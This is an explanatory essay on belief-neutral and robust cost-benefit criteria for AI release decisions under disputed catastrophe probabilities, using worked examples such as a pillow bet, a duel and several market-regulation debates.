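# Robust cost-benefit criteria for AI deployment under disagreement about risk probabilities

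## Deciding on a release when people disagree about the risk

A deployment rule determines when a company may release an AI system in full, may release it only in part, or must hold it back. One natural way to build such a rule is to weigh expected benefits against expected harms, as governments do for dams and road safety. For advanced AI, this requires estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and informed people disagree widely about that probability. A robust cost-benefit criterion is meant to handle this disagreement by approving or rejecting a release only when the answer is the same across the probabilities in dispute.

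Suppose a company has finished a new model. Everyone agrees that releasing it would bring benefits worth $10 billion. There is also a small chance that the released model contributes to a catastrophe costing $400 billion, for instance by helping attackers keep a power grid down for weeks. The company puts that chance at 1%. The regulator has seen the same test results and puts it at 5%. The public, according to a survey, puts it at 3%. All three are stakeholders, meaning those whose probability estimates the deployment rule takes into account. Should the release go ahead?

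These numbers are hypothetical, but companies and governments do have disputes of this kind. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's AI models, and the company complied by switching them off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but disagreed that a narrow way around one model's safeguards justified a recall. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce. In November the company voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced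 AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### Degrees of belief and expected value

A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief that something will happen. The probability of a die roll is easy to interpret because anyone can roll the die many times and count, but an event that would be the first of its kind has no past cases to count. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the first heart-transplant patient. Nobody had performed a similar operation before, so the surgeon's estimate of a 70% chance of survival expressed the surgeon's own confidence.

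Bets can give a stated probability a precise meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* defines your degree of belief in an event as the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The company in the example would buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar in the event of catastrophe for one cent, and the regulator would buy or sell the same ticket for five cents. But some people would refuse the bet, or would sell only at a higher price than they would pay, which suggests a belief too vague for any single number. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate of doom inside an AI lab can express deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as a safety alarm.

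Consistency requires the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe to add up to 100%. Somebody who gave them 1% and 98% would sell a ticket paying a dollar if catastrophe happened for 1 cent, and a ticket paying a dollar if it didn't for 98 cents. An opponent could buy both for 99 cents and collect a dollar whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. But 1% and 99% are consistent, and so are 5% and 95%. Neither the company nor the regulator has made a logical mistake, so checking their arithmetic won't settle their disagreement.

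The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 5 points in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 points if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. A companion who thought the chance of rain was only 40% would calculate an expected value of 6 for leaving it, and so should leave it at home.

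If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of releasing is $(10 − 400*p*) billion, and the expected value of holding back is zero.

| Stakeholder | Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1% | $4 billion | +$6 billion |
| Public | 3% | $12 billion | −$2 billion |
| Regulator | 5% | $20 billion | −$10 billion |

The two sides balance at 10/400, or 2.5%. This is the break-even probability, the probability of harm at which the expected benefit of releasing equals the expected loss. Anyone whose estimate lies below it should favour release, and anyone whose estimate lies above it should oppose release, as long as they accept the two dollar figures. (Decision theorists usually count in utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters, because a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. The sums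 have the same form.)

### Adding up over a society

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis does this calculation for everybody at once. The analyst puts a money value on each person's expected gains and losses, adds them, and recommends the project if the total is positive. Some people may lose, but the usual defence is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

The Pareto principle is more demanding. Under it, one option is better than another if at least one person is better off with it and nobody is worse off. Economists like the principle because they don't have to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. When the future is uncertain, they normally use each person's own probabilities to calculate whether that person's expected utility is higher. In the example, the principle therefore doesn't determine whether the release is better, because the company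 expects to be better off with it and members of the public who agree with the regulator expect to be worse off.

The standard objection to leaving the choice to the company, even though it knows the model best, is that much of the harm would be an externality, meaning that it would fall on people who had no part in the decision. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this with an AI developer and a population of households. Each household can decline to buy the product, but it cannot escape the harm from other people's use of it, and that harm grows with the number of users.

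An externality distorts the decision even when everyone agrees on the risk. Suppose the company would earn $3 billion of the $10 billion benefit, and would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion of the $400 billion loss. Its private break-even probability is then 3/20, or 15%, so it would expect to profit from releasing the model even if it accepted the regulator's estimate of 5%. The textbook remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm to others, which makes the company bear the whole expected cost. That tax is roughly $4 billion at the company's probability and $20 billion at the regulator's, so setting it requires choosing between the two estimates. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also assume that the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society, so in their model the externality and the disagreement both make the developer more willing to release.

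### Where the usual method breaks down

All of these calculations need one probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which surveys the rivals to expected utility theory, notes that the standard theory assumes a single probability for each event. When the stakeholders' probabilities fall on both sides of the break-even point, the analyst's choice of probability determines the decision.

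Whether stakeholders can reach agreement by talking depends on why they disagree. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) separates three sources of disagreement: people may have different information, they may have started from different beliefs before seeing any evidence, or they may react wrongly to the evidence, for example out of overconfidence. Differences in information are the easiest to resolve. Well-known theorems show that rational people with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly go on disagreeing merely because they have seen different facts. The theorems do not apply when people start from different beliefs, and when evidence is scarce, those beliefs largely determine each person's estimate of the risk.

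Testing the model more thoroughly reduces disagreement about risk less than one would expect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of how AI companies handle risk, finds that they mostly decide what is acceptable by using capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. These tests measure what a model can do, so two people can look at the same result and still disagree about how likely it is that someone will use that ability to cause a disaster and that the safeguards will fail. Estimates differ widely in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median estimate of the chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 is 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

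People also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the benefits, and methods for handling disputed probabilities do not resolve that disagreement. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the Australians surveyed would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. Because the question fixed the probability, their refusal reflects what they value.

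### Four ways to choose a probability

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong imagine a social planner and ask, "which belief should the planner use?" There are four main candidates.

- **Use the regulator's estimate.** At 5%, the company must hold the model back.
- **Use an average.** The plain average of the three estimates is 3%, so the answer is again to hold back, though by a small margin.
- **Use the worst estimate.** The planner looks at each option under the belief that is least favourable to it, and picks the option that does best on that test. Here that also means holding back.
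- **Demand a result that holds under all of them.** Release is better at 1% and worse at 5%, so there is no verdict.

Aviation offers a precedent for letting the regulator decide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But that standard only settles how much risk to tolerate. Aviation has accident records to compare with it, whereas a regulator of advanced AI would also have to estimate the risk, and there is no special reason to think its estimate would be right. Averaging the estimates depends on how they are weighted, so it is less fair than it looks. If the company's estimate counts three times as much as the regulator's because its engineers know the model, the average is 2%, which is low enough to release. The worst-estimate rule avoids the dispute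 over weights, but it lets whoever gives the highest estimate of the risk determine the decision. The usual objection to this rule is that it is too pessimistic.

To demand a result that holds under all the estimates, one has to settle what "all" covers. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong include the compromises between the stakeholders' beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves. A mixture of beliefs, which mathematicians call a convex combination, is a weighted average of the stakeholders' probability distributions, with weights that are not negative and sum to one. With two people and one event this is simple. Give the company's 1% a weight of *w* and the regulator's 5% the remaining 1 − *w*, and the mixture is

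*p* = *w* × 1% + (1 − *w*) × 5%.

A weight of one half gives 3%, and a weight of three quarters gives 2%. As *w* rises from 0 to 1, the mixture takes every value from 5% down to 1%. Including the public's 3% estimate therefore does not change the range, whereas including another stakeholder's estimate of 8% would raise its upper end to 8%.

Releasing the model is better for every *w* above 0.625 and worse for every *w* below it, so there is no verdict, and an argument about the proper weights would be an argument about the decision itself. The weights would not matter if the benefit were large or small enough. At $25 billion, the break-even probability would be 6.25% and release would be better under every mixture, while at $2 billion it would be 0.5% and holding back would be better under every mixture. In either case, the company and the regulator could accept the same decision while still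 disagreeing about the risk. The belief-neutral criterion applies this idea by ranking one option above another only if the first is at least as good under every reasonable belief and better under at least one.

### Rare disasters and missing prices

Nobody needs such a device for everyday risks, because a market has often priced them already. Suppose that insurers, leaving aside their costs and profits, charge $300 a year to cover a $300,000 house against total loss by fire. That price implies a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000. Outsiders have good reason to trust this figure, because insurers have records of many fires and would lose customers to competitors if they charged far too much, or lose money if they charged far too little.

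The catastrophes at issue in a release decision are tail events, which are very unlikely outcomes with very large losses. Few or no records of such events exist. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from AI, describes many of the risks as unanticipated as well as unobserved, so analysts cannot list every event that needs a probability.

Prices are a poor substitute here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that the world would end, with a million pounds to collect if he was right. He could not have spent the winnings, so the odds he accepted are weak evidence of what he or the bookmaker believed. People would survive a smaller disaster to collect a payout, but insurance against it may be unavailable. Guerreiro and colleagues point to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related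 liabilities from corporate policies.

The belief-neutral criterion could help most where probabilities are hardest to estimate, but it may also have the most problems there. It is unclear whether it gives verdicts often enough to be useful, since estimates as close as 1% and 5% can already leave it without one. Regulators may also lack a good reason to follow it, since one who sincerely believes the probability is 5% would have to treat 1% as equally worth testing. Finally, it may not work for rare catastrophes, where estimates may differ by a factor of a thousand and nobody can put an upper limit on the loss.

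## A bet over a pillow: the criterion and the argument for it

Brunnermeier and colleagues introduce the belief-neutral criterion with a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who disagreed about the filling of a pillow. Joe thought there was a 90% chance that it was natural down, and Bob thought there was a 10% chance. They bet $100, which Bob would pay Joe if the filling was natural and Joe would pay Bob if it was artificial. They could only find out by cutting the pillow open, which would ruin it, so they agreed that the winner would buy a new one for $50.

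Joe saw a 0.9 probability of gaining $50 (the stake minus the price of the new pillow) and a 0.1 probability of losing $100, so his expected gain was 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35. Bob's calculation was the same with the fillings swapped, so he also expected to gain $35. Under the Pareto principle, the bet is therefore better than no bet. But the bet could only move $100 from one man to the other and destroy a pillow that would take $50 to replace, so the two men were certain to lose $50 between them, even though their expected gains added up to $70.

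The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". Joe and Bob agree to the bet only because their beliefs conflict, and they would no longer agree to it if either persuaded the other.

### One belief for both men

The criterion removes the conflict by applying the same probability to everybody. If *p* is the probability of natural down, Joe's expected gain is 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 150*p* − 100. Bob's is 50(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 50 − 150*p*, so the two gains add up to −50 whatever *p* is.

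| Probability of natural down | Joe's expected gain | Bob's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (Joe's belief) | +$35 | −$85 | −$50 |
| 50% (equal mixture) | −$25 | −$25 | −$50 |
| 10% (Bob's belief) | −$85 | +$35 | −$50 |

Even by Joe's own estimate, then, Bob loses more from the bet than Joe gains, and by Bob's estimate, Joe loses more than Bob gains. Whatever is in the pillow, the two of them together will end up poorer.

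Brunnermeier and colleagues turn this into two formal criteria. The simpler one starts from a fixed welfare function, which is a rule for adding up how well off everyone is. Write *E*ₕ for the expected value under a mixture of beliefs *h*. The social value of an option *x* under that mixture is

*W*ₕ(*x*) = λ₁*E*ₕ[*u*₁(*x*)] + … + λₙ*E*ₕ[*u*ₙ(*x*)],

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the utilities of the *n* people and the λs set how much each person's welfare counts. Option *x* is belief-neutral superior to option *y* if *W*ₕ(*x*) is at least as large as *W*ₕ(*y*) for every mixture *h*, and larger for at least one. If Joe and Bob count equally and care only about their average winnings, no bet beats the bet by $50 under every mixture.

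That verdict depends on the λs. If Joe's welfare counted three times as much as Bob's, the bet would look good under Joe's belief, because 3 × 35 exceeds 85, but still bad under Bob's, so the criterion would give no verdict. This happens whenever Joe's weight is more than about 2.4 times Bob's.

The second version avoids fixing the λs by extending the Pareto principle. An option is belief-neutral Pareto inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ from belief to belief. Under Joe's belief, the bet is an expected transfer of $80 from Bob to Joe plus a ruined pillow. If Bob instead gave Joe $80 and they left the pillow intact, Joe would have $80 rather than an expected $35, and Bob would lose $80 rather than an expected $85. Under Bob's belief, the better alternative is for Joe to give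 Bob $80, and at 50% it is to leave the pillow intact with no transfer. For any probability *p* that Joe wins, a transfer of 100(2*p* − 1) dollars from Bob to Joe leaves Joe better off than the bet by 50*p* dollars and Bob by 50(1 − *p*). Their combined gain is the price of the pillow. The bet therefore fails this test too, whatever weight Joe's welfare receives.

However, a planner who doesn't know *p* can't tell which transfer to make, but no transfer is needed here. If the men don't bet, the pillow stays intact and any transfer would help one man at the other's expense, so not betting is efficient under every belief. Brunnermeier and colleagues conclude that the planner can prefer no bet to the bet even without a welfare function.

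The destroyed pillow is an obvious loss, but a bet can be wasteful even if it destroys nothing. Suppose two people have $100 each, and each values wealth at its square root, so that an extra dollar matters less the richer they are. Without a bet, their utilities add up to 10 + 10 = 20. If they bet $50 on some event, one ends up with $150 and the other with $50, and the total is about 12.2 + 7.1 = 19.3. This total is the same whoever wins, so the bet lowers their expected total utility under any belief about the event. Brunnermeier and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that speculation between cautious investors is wasteful when they trade only because they disagree.

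### What the planner must know

The argument assumes that the planner knows some of the beliefs are distorted but does not know which ones. A planner who knew the correct belief would not need to test any others. If nobody's belief were distorted, overruling what Joe and Bob both want would be harder to justify.

A planner could sometimes establish the first premise by asking the bettors why they are betting. Joe and Bob might enjoy the bet enough to make it worth a pillow, and then there is nothing to correct. If each says he is betting because he expects to win, at least one of them is overconfident. In financial markets, the planner can infer distorted beliefs by ruling out other explanations. Many people invest heavily in their own employer's shares or in closely related companies, and Brunnermeier and colleagues point to evidence that they tend to lose money on these investments. These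 investors cannot be hedging, since someone whose salary already depends on a company would reduce risk by investing elsewhere. Inside knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because well-informed investors would make money on average.

This premise is harder to establish for AI, where people may disagree only because they started from different beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues set such cases aside to focus on people who misread evidence. A regulator applying their argument to an AI release therefore needs a weaker first premise, such as that 1% and 5% cannot both be the right estimate.

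The justification for overruling Joe and Bob is a modified version of the libertarian principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. On the usual reading, Bob has no complaint, because he expects to gain. Brunnermeier and colleagues instead judge the harm by the belief of the person who causes it. Joe expects the bet to cost Bob $85, so by his own belief he is imposing an externality on Bob, and Bob, by his, is doing the same to Joe. According to a footnote, one of the three co-authors objects to using the word "externality" this broadly.

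The criterion is paternalistic, since it gives no weight to what people want given their own beliefs. But it only applies to groups. If an investor puts most of her savings into one company's shares, a cautious friend may think she is making a mistake. There is no second party whose conflicting belief reveals a loss, so the planner would have to side with the friend or the investor, and the criterion gives no grounds for siding with either.

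### Why all the mixtures count

The pillow bet loses $50 under any probability from 0% to 100%, so it hardly matters which beliefs the planner tests, though in most other cases the choice matters a great deal. Brunnermeier and colleagues give two reasons for starting with all the mixtures of the parties' beliefs. This set includes the most extreme views anyone holds, such as those of pessimists who cannot bet against a rising market and so have little effect on its prices. It also fits the criterion's purpose of detecting losses that arise from disagreement. If everyone shares the same mistake, the truth may lie outside the set and the criterion can miss the resulting harm, which is a serious problem for disasters that nobody has observed.

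They let the planner change the set. A planner with good reason to think the truth lies in some wider range can add that range, and one who knows a belief is wrong can drop it, even if somebody holds it. But dropping a belief means taking a side, so each exclusion needs independent evidence if the test is to stay neutral.

The planner should also drop mixtures that conflict with facts everyone accepts. For example, suppose 1,000 drivers know that ten of them will crash this year, but each thinks nearly all ten will be other people. Wearing a seat belt is worth $1,000 to a driver who crashes, and it costs each driver $5 in discomfort. A driver who puts her own risk at 0.1% expects only $1 of benefit, so she leaves the belt off. A law requiring belts brings $10,000 of benefit at a cost of $5,000. Every reasonable belief implies ten crashes, so the law comes out $5,000 ahead under all of them,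 even though the drivers disagree about who will crash. (The numbers are invented, but Brunnermeier and colleagues apply the same reasoning to seat-belt laws and to the capital that banks must hold against losses.) For a first-of-its-kind AI catastrophe, there is no agreed total that would let the planner rule out mixtures in this way.

The criterion can also favour speculation. In a longer version of their paper, Brunnermeier and colleagues find that a price bubble is harmful under every reasonable belief if it leads to wasteful investment, and that borrowing to buy shares is harmful if it later forces costly sales. But they describe another market in which buyers stay away because they fear that sellers are offloading bad assets. Optimists who hope to resell at a higher price can restart trade there, and the bubble is then beneficial under every reasonable belief.

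### A pillow that might be poisonous

If the story changes slightly, the criterion no longer determines whether the bet is good or bad. Bob is now 90% sure that the pillow contains poison, while Joe is 90% sure that it contains harmless cotton. They again bet $100. If the pillow contains cotton, Joe wins and spends $50 on a replacement. If it contains poison, Bob wins, and removing the pillow from circulation is worth another $100.

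If *q* is the probability of poison, the bet has a total expected value of 100*q* − 50(1 − *q*), or 150*q* − 50. This is −$35 under Joe's belief and +$85 under Bob's, and it changes sign at *q* = 1/3. Cutting the pillow open is therefore wasteful if Joe is right but worthwhile if Bob is, and the planner does not know which of them to believe.

Brunnermeier and colleagues tell the planner to choose an option that is efficient under every reasonable belief, if there is one, and to avoid any option that is inefficient under every reasonable belief. Otherwise, the planner should "avoid any market intervention". In the poisonous-pillow case no option falls into either group, so the planner should leave Joe and Bob to their bet. Non-intervention is a natural default for a market, where the people harmed by a mistake are mostly the ones who chose to trade. Applied literally to an AI release, it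 would mean letting the company go ahead, even though the consequences would also affect people who never agreed to the risk. Some other rules for such cases lead to the opposite decision.

### Why a release resembles the poisonous pillow

The first pillow bet has the same total cost whatever the filling, and the parties disagree only about who will pay. The parties to a release decision disagree about whether there will be a loss. Society gains from the release unless the model causes a catastrophe, in which case it loses. Whether the expected total is a gain or a loss therefore depends on the disputed probability, as it does with the poisonous pillow.

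Let *B* be the benefit of a release that goes well and *L* the loss if it ends in catastrophe. Holding the model back is worth zero. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, releasing has an expected value of

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* = *B* − *p*(*B* + *L*).

Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability:

*p** = *B*/(*B* + *L*).

This formula assumes that a catastrophe wipes out the benefit. The earlier example counted the benefit whether or not a catastrophe occurred, so its break-even point was 10/400, or 2.5%. With this formula, it would be 10/410, or about 2.4%. The difference is negligible when the loss is much larger than the benefit.

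Because the expected value is linear in *p*, the planner can test every mixture of the estimates by checking the expected value at the lowest and highest ones. A mixture that gives weight *w* to the lowest estimate and 1 − *w* to the highest has an expected value of *w* times the value at the lowest plus (1 − *w*) times the value at the highest. If both values are positive, every weighted average of them is positive, and likewise if both are negative, so estimates in between don't affect the verdict.

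Take a benefit of $10 billion and a loss of $1,000 billion. The break-even probability is 10/1,010, or about 0.99%.

| Lowest and highest estimates | Value of release at the lowest | Value of release at the highest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.5% | +$9.0 billion | +$5.0 billion | Release |
| 2% and 10% | −$10.2 billion | −$91.0 billion | Hold back |
| 0.1% and 5% | +$9.0 billion | −$40.5 billion | No verdict |

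The criterion settles the decision unless *p** lies between the stakeholders' estimates. It therefore settles the first two rows, even though the estimates there differ by a factor of five. In the third row, *p** lies between the estimates, and release is better only under mixtures that give the lower estimate a weight of more than about 82%.

Whether a disagreement about risk matters also depends on the size of the stakes. For estimates of 0.1% and 5%, release is better under every mixture of the two if the loss is less than 19 times the benefit, and holding back is better if the loss is more than 999 times the benefit. Between those ratios, the criterion gives no verdict. That range covers many of the stakes one might plausibly assign to a powerful model.

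The criterion can matter even in the first two rows. The stakeholders there would agree without it if each judged the release by its effect on everyone, but a company counting only its own gains and losses might not. The company in the earlier example, whose private break-even probability is 15%, would want to release even at a 10% risk. The criterion uses the company's estimate of the risk but applies it to the whole $1,000 billion loss, just as it applies Joe's belief to Bob's losses as well as to Joe's gains.

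One weakness of relying on the two extremes is that a single stakeholder with an unusually high or low estimate can prevent a clear verdict, however many others disagree. If someone joined the first group with an estimate of 1%, just above the break-even point, the case for release would no longer pass.

### Should anyone stop two consenting adults?

The most direct attack on this approach comes from Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*. Duffie has no illusions about human judgement, and begins with a finding that 94% of university professors believe they are better at their jobs than their average colleague. But suppose that two investors want to trade, each knows that the other simply has a different view of the odds, and nobody else will suffer. Duffie sees no good reason for the state to stop them. Both expect to gain, and Duffie finds the Pareto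 principle more persuasive than any rule that would forbid the trade. (He is more open to intervening when gamblers have an addiction with a demonstrable neurological basis.)

He also asks why beliefs should be treated differently from tastes. Economists accept trades that happen because one person prefers apples and the other bananas, and someone who only watches what people buy may be unable to distinguish a belief from a taste. Suppose a trader will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a city floods. She may think a flood is 60% likely, or she may think it is 50% likely but care one and a half times as much about having a dollar in a flood as in dry weather. Her choices would be the same either way, so a ban on trades that rest on differences in belief would have to treat identical behaviour differently.

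Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, take the opposite view and treat beliefs as different from preferences. People try to persuade each other about probabilities, which would make little sense if a probability were just a preference. If two people put the chance of the same event at one third and two thirds, at least one of them is wrong, which is not true when they only differ in taste. This argument doesn't require either person to be irrational, so it is easier to apply to AI than one that depends on proving overconfidence. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, add that people with mistaken beliefs make choices they would reject if they knew the truth, so respecting what people want does not always mean respecting what they choose.

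This reply seems right about beliefs, but it doesn't fully answer Duffie on liberty. People are free to make many decisions they would regret if they knew more, and knowing only that one of two people is wrong gives an outsider a fairly weak reason to stop both. I expect many readers to side with Duffie on a private bet over a pillow. But he explicitly sets aside harm to third parties, which is the main concern in a release decision. For example, the people who would suffer from an attack on a power grid have not consented to the risk.

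Duffie's practical objection is that regulators cannot tell why people trade. An airline that bets on a rise in the oil price may be confident that the price will rise, or may want protection against higher fuel bills. A dealer who buys shares from a client who wants to sell quickly is gambling but also providing a service. The Volcker rule, a US restriction on speculative trading by banks, exempts both hedging and this kind of dealing, and Duffie doubts that regulators can distinguish them from speculation. On an anonymous exchange, where a computer matches the orders, regulators may not even be able to identify the two sides of a trade.

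A regulator considering a release needs to know the stakeholders' probabilities but not their motives for trading. Probabilities are also hard to observe, though, because a company that reports a 0.1% risk may believe it or may just want permission to release. Gilboa and colleagues warn that rules that rely on stated beliefs may invite manipulation.

### The no-betting criterion

Gilboa and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, the no-betting criterion, which does not require anyone to report a belief. One option is better than another if everyone it affects prefers it and there is some single belief that would make them all prefer it. Nobody has to actually hold that belief.

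They illustrate it with two deals. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. Each stakes a dollar, and both expect to profit. No shared belief could make the bet attractive to both, because any probability that favours Ann counts against Bill. In the other deal, Agnes wants to start a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but does not want to risk her own money. Barry puts it at 30% but is willing to invest the $1 million in return for half the profit, because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. This deal does not depend on their disagreement. Agnes risks nothing and Barry expects to gain at any probability above one in six, so both would still want the deal if they shared any belief above that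 threshold.

The no-betting criterion does not rank the pillow bet above leaving the pillow alone, since Joe gains only if the probability of natural down is above two thirds and Bob only if it is below one third. But it doesn't rank the bet lower, because both men want to bet. The belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues can rank it lower because it disregards what people expect under their own, possibly distorted, beliefs. A company that expects to profit from releasing a model will not prefer to hold it back, so the no-betting criterion can never rank holding back above release over the company's objection. The belief-neutral criterion can, as it does for estimates of 2% and 10% in the table above.

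The two rules also differ in which beliefs they admit. Gilboa and colleagues allow the shared belief to lie outside the mixtures, because if some people are wrong, all of them may be. They concede that this creates a loophole: any bet can be justified by adding to its description a far-fetched event in which both sides enjoy eternal bliss, then choosing a shared belief that gives the event enough weight. Mixtures avoid this problem as long as everyone gives the event zero probability, because a weighted average of their beliefs then gives it zero probability too.

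### Three conditions that rule out regulation

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, argue that a regulator who wants to be consistent cannot ban bets like Ann and Bill's. They set three conditions for a regulator who has no information of its own about the odds:

- If everyone in a trade has the same belief and expects to gain, the regulator allows it. (Unanimity)
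- If the regulator allows several unrelated trades, each among people who share a belief, it also allows them as a package. (Merge-proofness)
- If the regulator allows a package of two unrelated trades, it also allows each of them alone. (Independence of irrelevant trade)

All three sound reasonable, but together they force the regulator to allow every trade that its participants want. To show this, Crès and Tvede add two cautious people to the oil bet. Cai will have plenty of money if oil is expensive and almost none if it is cheap, and Djal is in the opposite position.

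| Person | Chance that oil ends above $100 | Money before trading (above / below $100) | Money after trading (above / below $100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2/3 | $1 / $1 | $2 / $0 |
| Bill | 1/3 | $1 / $1 | $0 / $2 |
| Cai | 2/3 | $2 / $0.10 | $1 / $1.10 |
| Djal | 1/3 | $0.10 / $2 | $1.10 / $1 |

Ann could trade with Cai, who shares her belief and wants insurance. Bill could do the same with Djal. Unanimity requires the regulator to allow both trades, and merge-proofness requires it to allow them as a package. All four people would end up with the same money if Ann bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. If the regulator allows the package under that description, independence requires it to allow Ann and Bill's bet alone.

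Crès and Tvede show that the no-betting criterion violates only the merging condition, while the belief-neutral criterion violates both merging and independence. They regard merging as the contentious condition, and a simplified version of one of their examples suggests why. Suppose one group's trade gains a unit of welfare if some event happens and loses two if it doesn't, while another group's trade does the reverse. Each group is confident that its own trade will pay off. Both trades pass the belief-neutral test separately, but together they lose one unit whatever happens. A regulator who approved both would be approving a certain loss, so violating the merging condition here seems sensible rather than inconsistent.

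Crès and Tvede also consider a starker objection. Two patients can each take a pink pill or refuse it. One choice will save both of them and the other will kill both, but they disagree about which is which, so one takes the pill and the other refuses. A regulator who meets both patients knows that one of them is about to die, although a regulator who meets only one has no basis for interfering. Crès and Tvede reply that no single probability that God exists would justify both a believer's religious observance and an atheist's lack of it, yet hardly anyone thinks the state should step in. They fear that a regulator allowed to intervene whenever people's choices rest on incompatible beliefs would become very intrusive.

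That worry is reasonable when each person bears the consequences of their own choice. A release is more like one patient choosing for both. The theorem covers only trades in which every participant expects to gain and nobody else is affected, so it doesn't apply to a release that some people expect to harm them.

### Restricting the bets

Blume and colleagues share the worry about spurious unanimity but think the belief-neutral Pareto principle leaves too much undecided. They call a ranking that must hold for a whole collection of beliefs "incredibly incomplete". Their simulations compare a complete market, in which people can bet on every possible event, with one in which they can only save and borrow. Even with the true probability fixed at 50%, more than half of the combinations of beliefs they examine leave the two markets unranked, because one person gains from the restriction and the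 other loses.

They therefore use a worst-case rule, which judges each market by how the worst-off person fares under the least favourable combination of beliefs and true probabilities. This always produces a ranking, but it is pessimistic, as worst-case rules usually are. In the simulations, two people have incomes that move in opposite directions, so they have a reason to insure each other, and they may also disagree slightly about the odds. When one correctly thinks the chance of a given state is 50% and the other thinks it is 55%, the second keeps losing bets and blaming bad luck. After 100 periods, that person's average consumption has fallen from 0.493 to 0.432 of the total. The overall loss of welfare is equivalent to a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption.

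When the beliefs and the true probability can each lie anywhere from 45% to 55%, the worst case under the savings-only market is better than the worst case under complete markets by the equivalent of a permanent 22.1% rise in consumption. The gain is 20.0% with a tight borrowing limit and smaller with a transaction tax. Complete markets do better if people's beliefs are close enough to the truth, for instance between 49% and 51% when the true probability is 50%, because restrictions then block useful insurance while preventing few bad bets. These figures are meant as illustrations, and a real policy would need a more realistic model.

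A more recent proposal would leave the market open and change its prices. Beißner and Riedel (2025), in *Belief-neutral efficiency in financial markets*, show that ordinary market equilibria generally fail the belief-neutral test, but can pass it if contracts with disputed odds have nonlinear prices. Under nonlinear pricing, a ticket can cost more to buy than it brings in when sold. For example, if a ticket on natural down cost 90 cents to buy and brought in only 10 cents when sold, neither Joe nor Bob would expect to profit from trading it. Suitable transaction costs can have a similar effect. Beißner and Riedel find that nonlinear pricing can curb betting without hindering legitimate hedging. If so, it would answer much of Duffie's practical objection, because the regulator would have to identify the contracts with disputed odds but not why anyone was buying them.

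## Duels and AI races: agreement that rests on opposite beliefs

The bet over the pillow cost Joe and Bob $50 between them. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a similar agreement with much higher stakes. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each man values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win.

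If each man thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, fighting has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 for him, so both prefer it to calling off the duel. Under the Pareto principle, the duel is therefore better than no duel. But one man will end up with 1 and the other with −5, so the total is −4 whoever wins. A man wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Their chances add up to 100%, so both can want to fight only if they disagree about who is likely to win.

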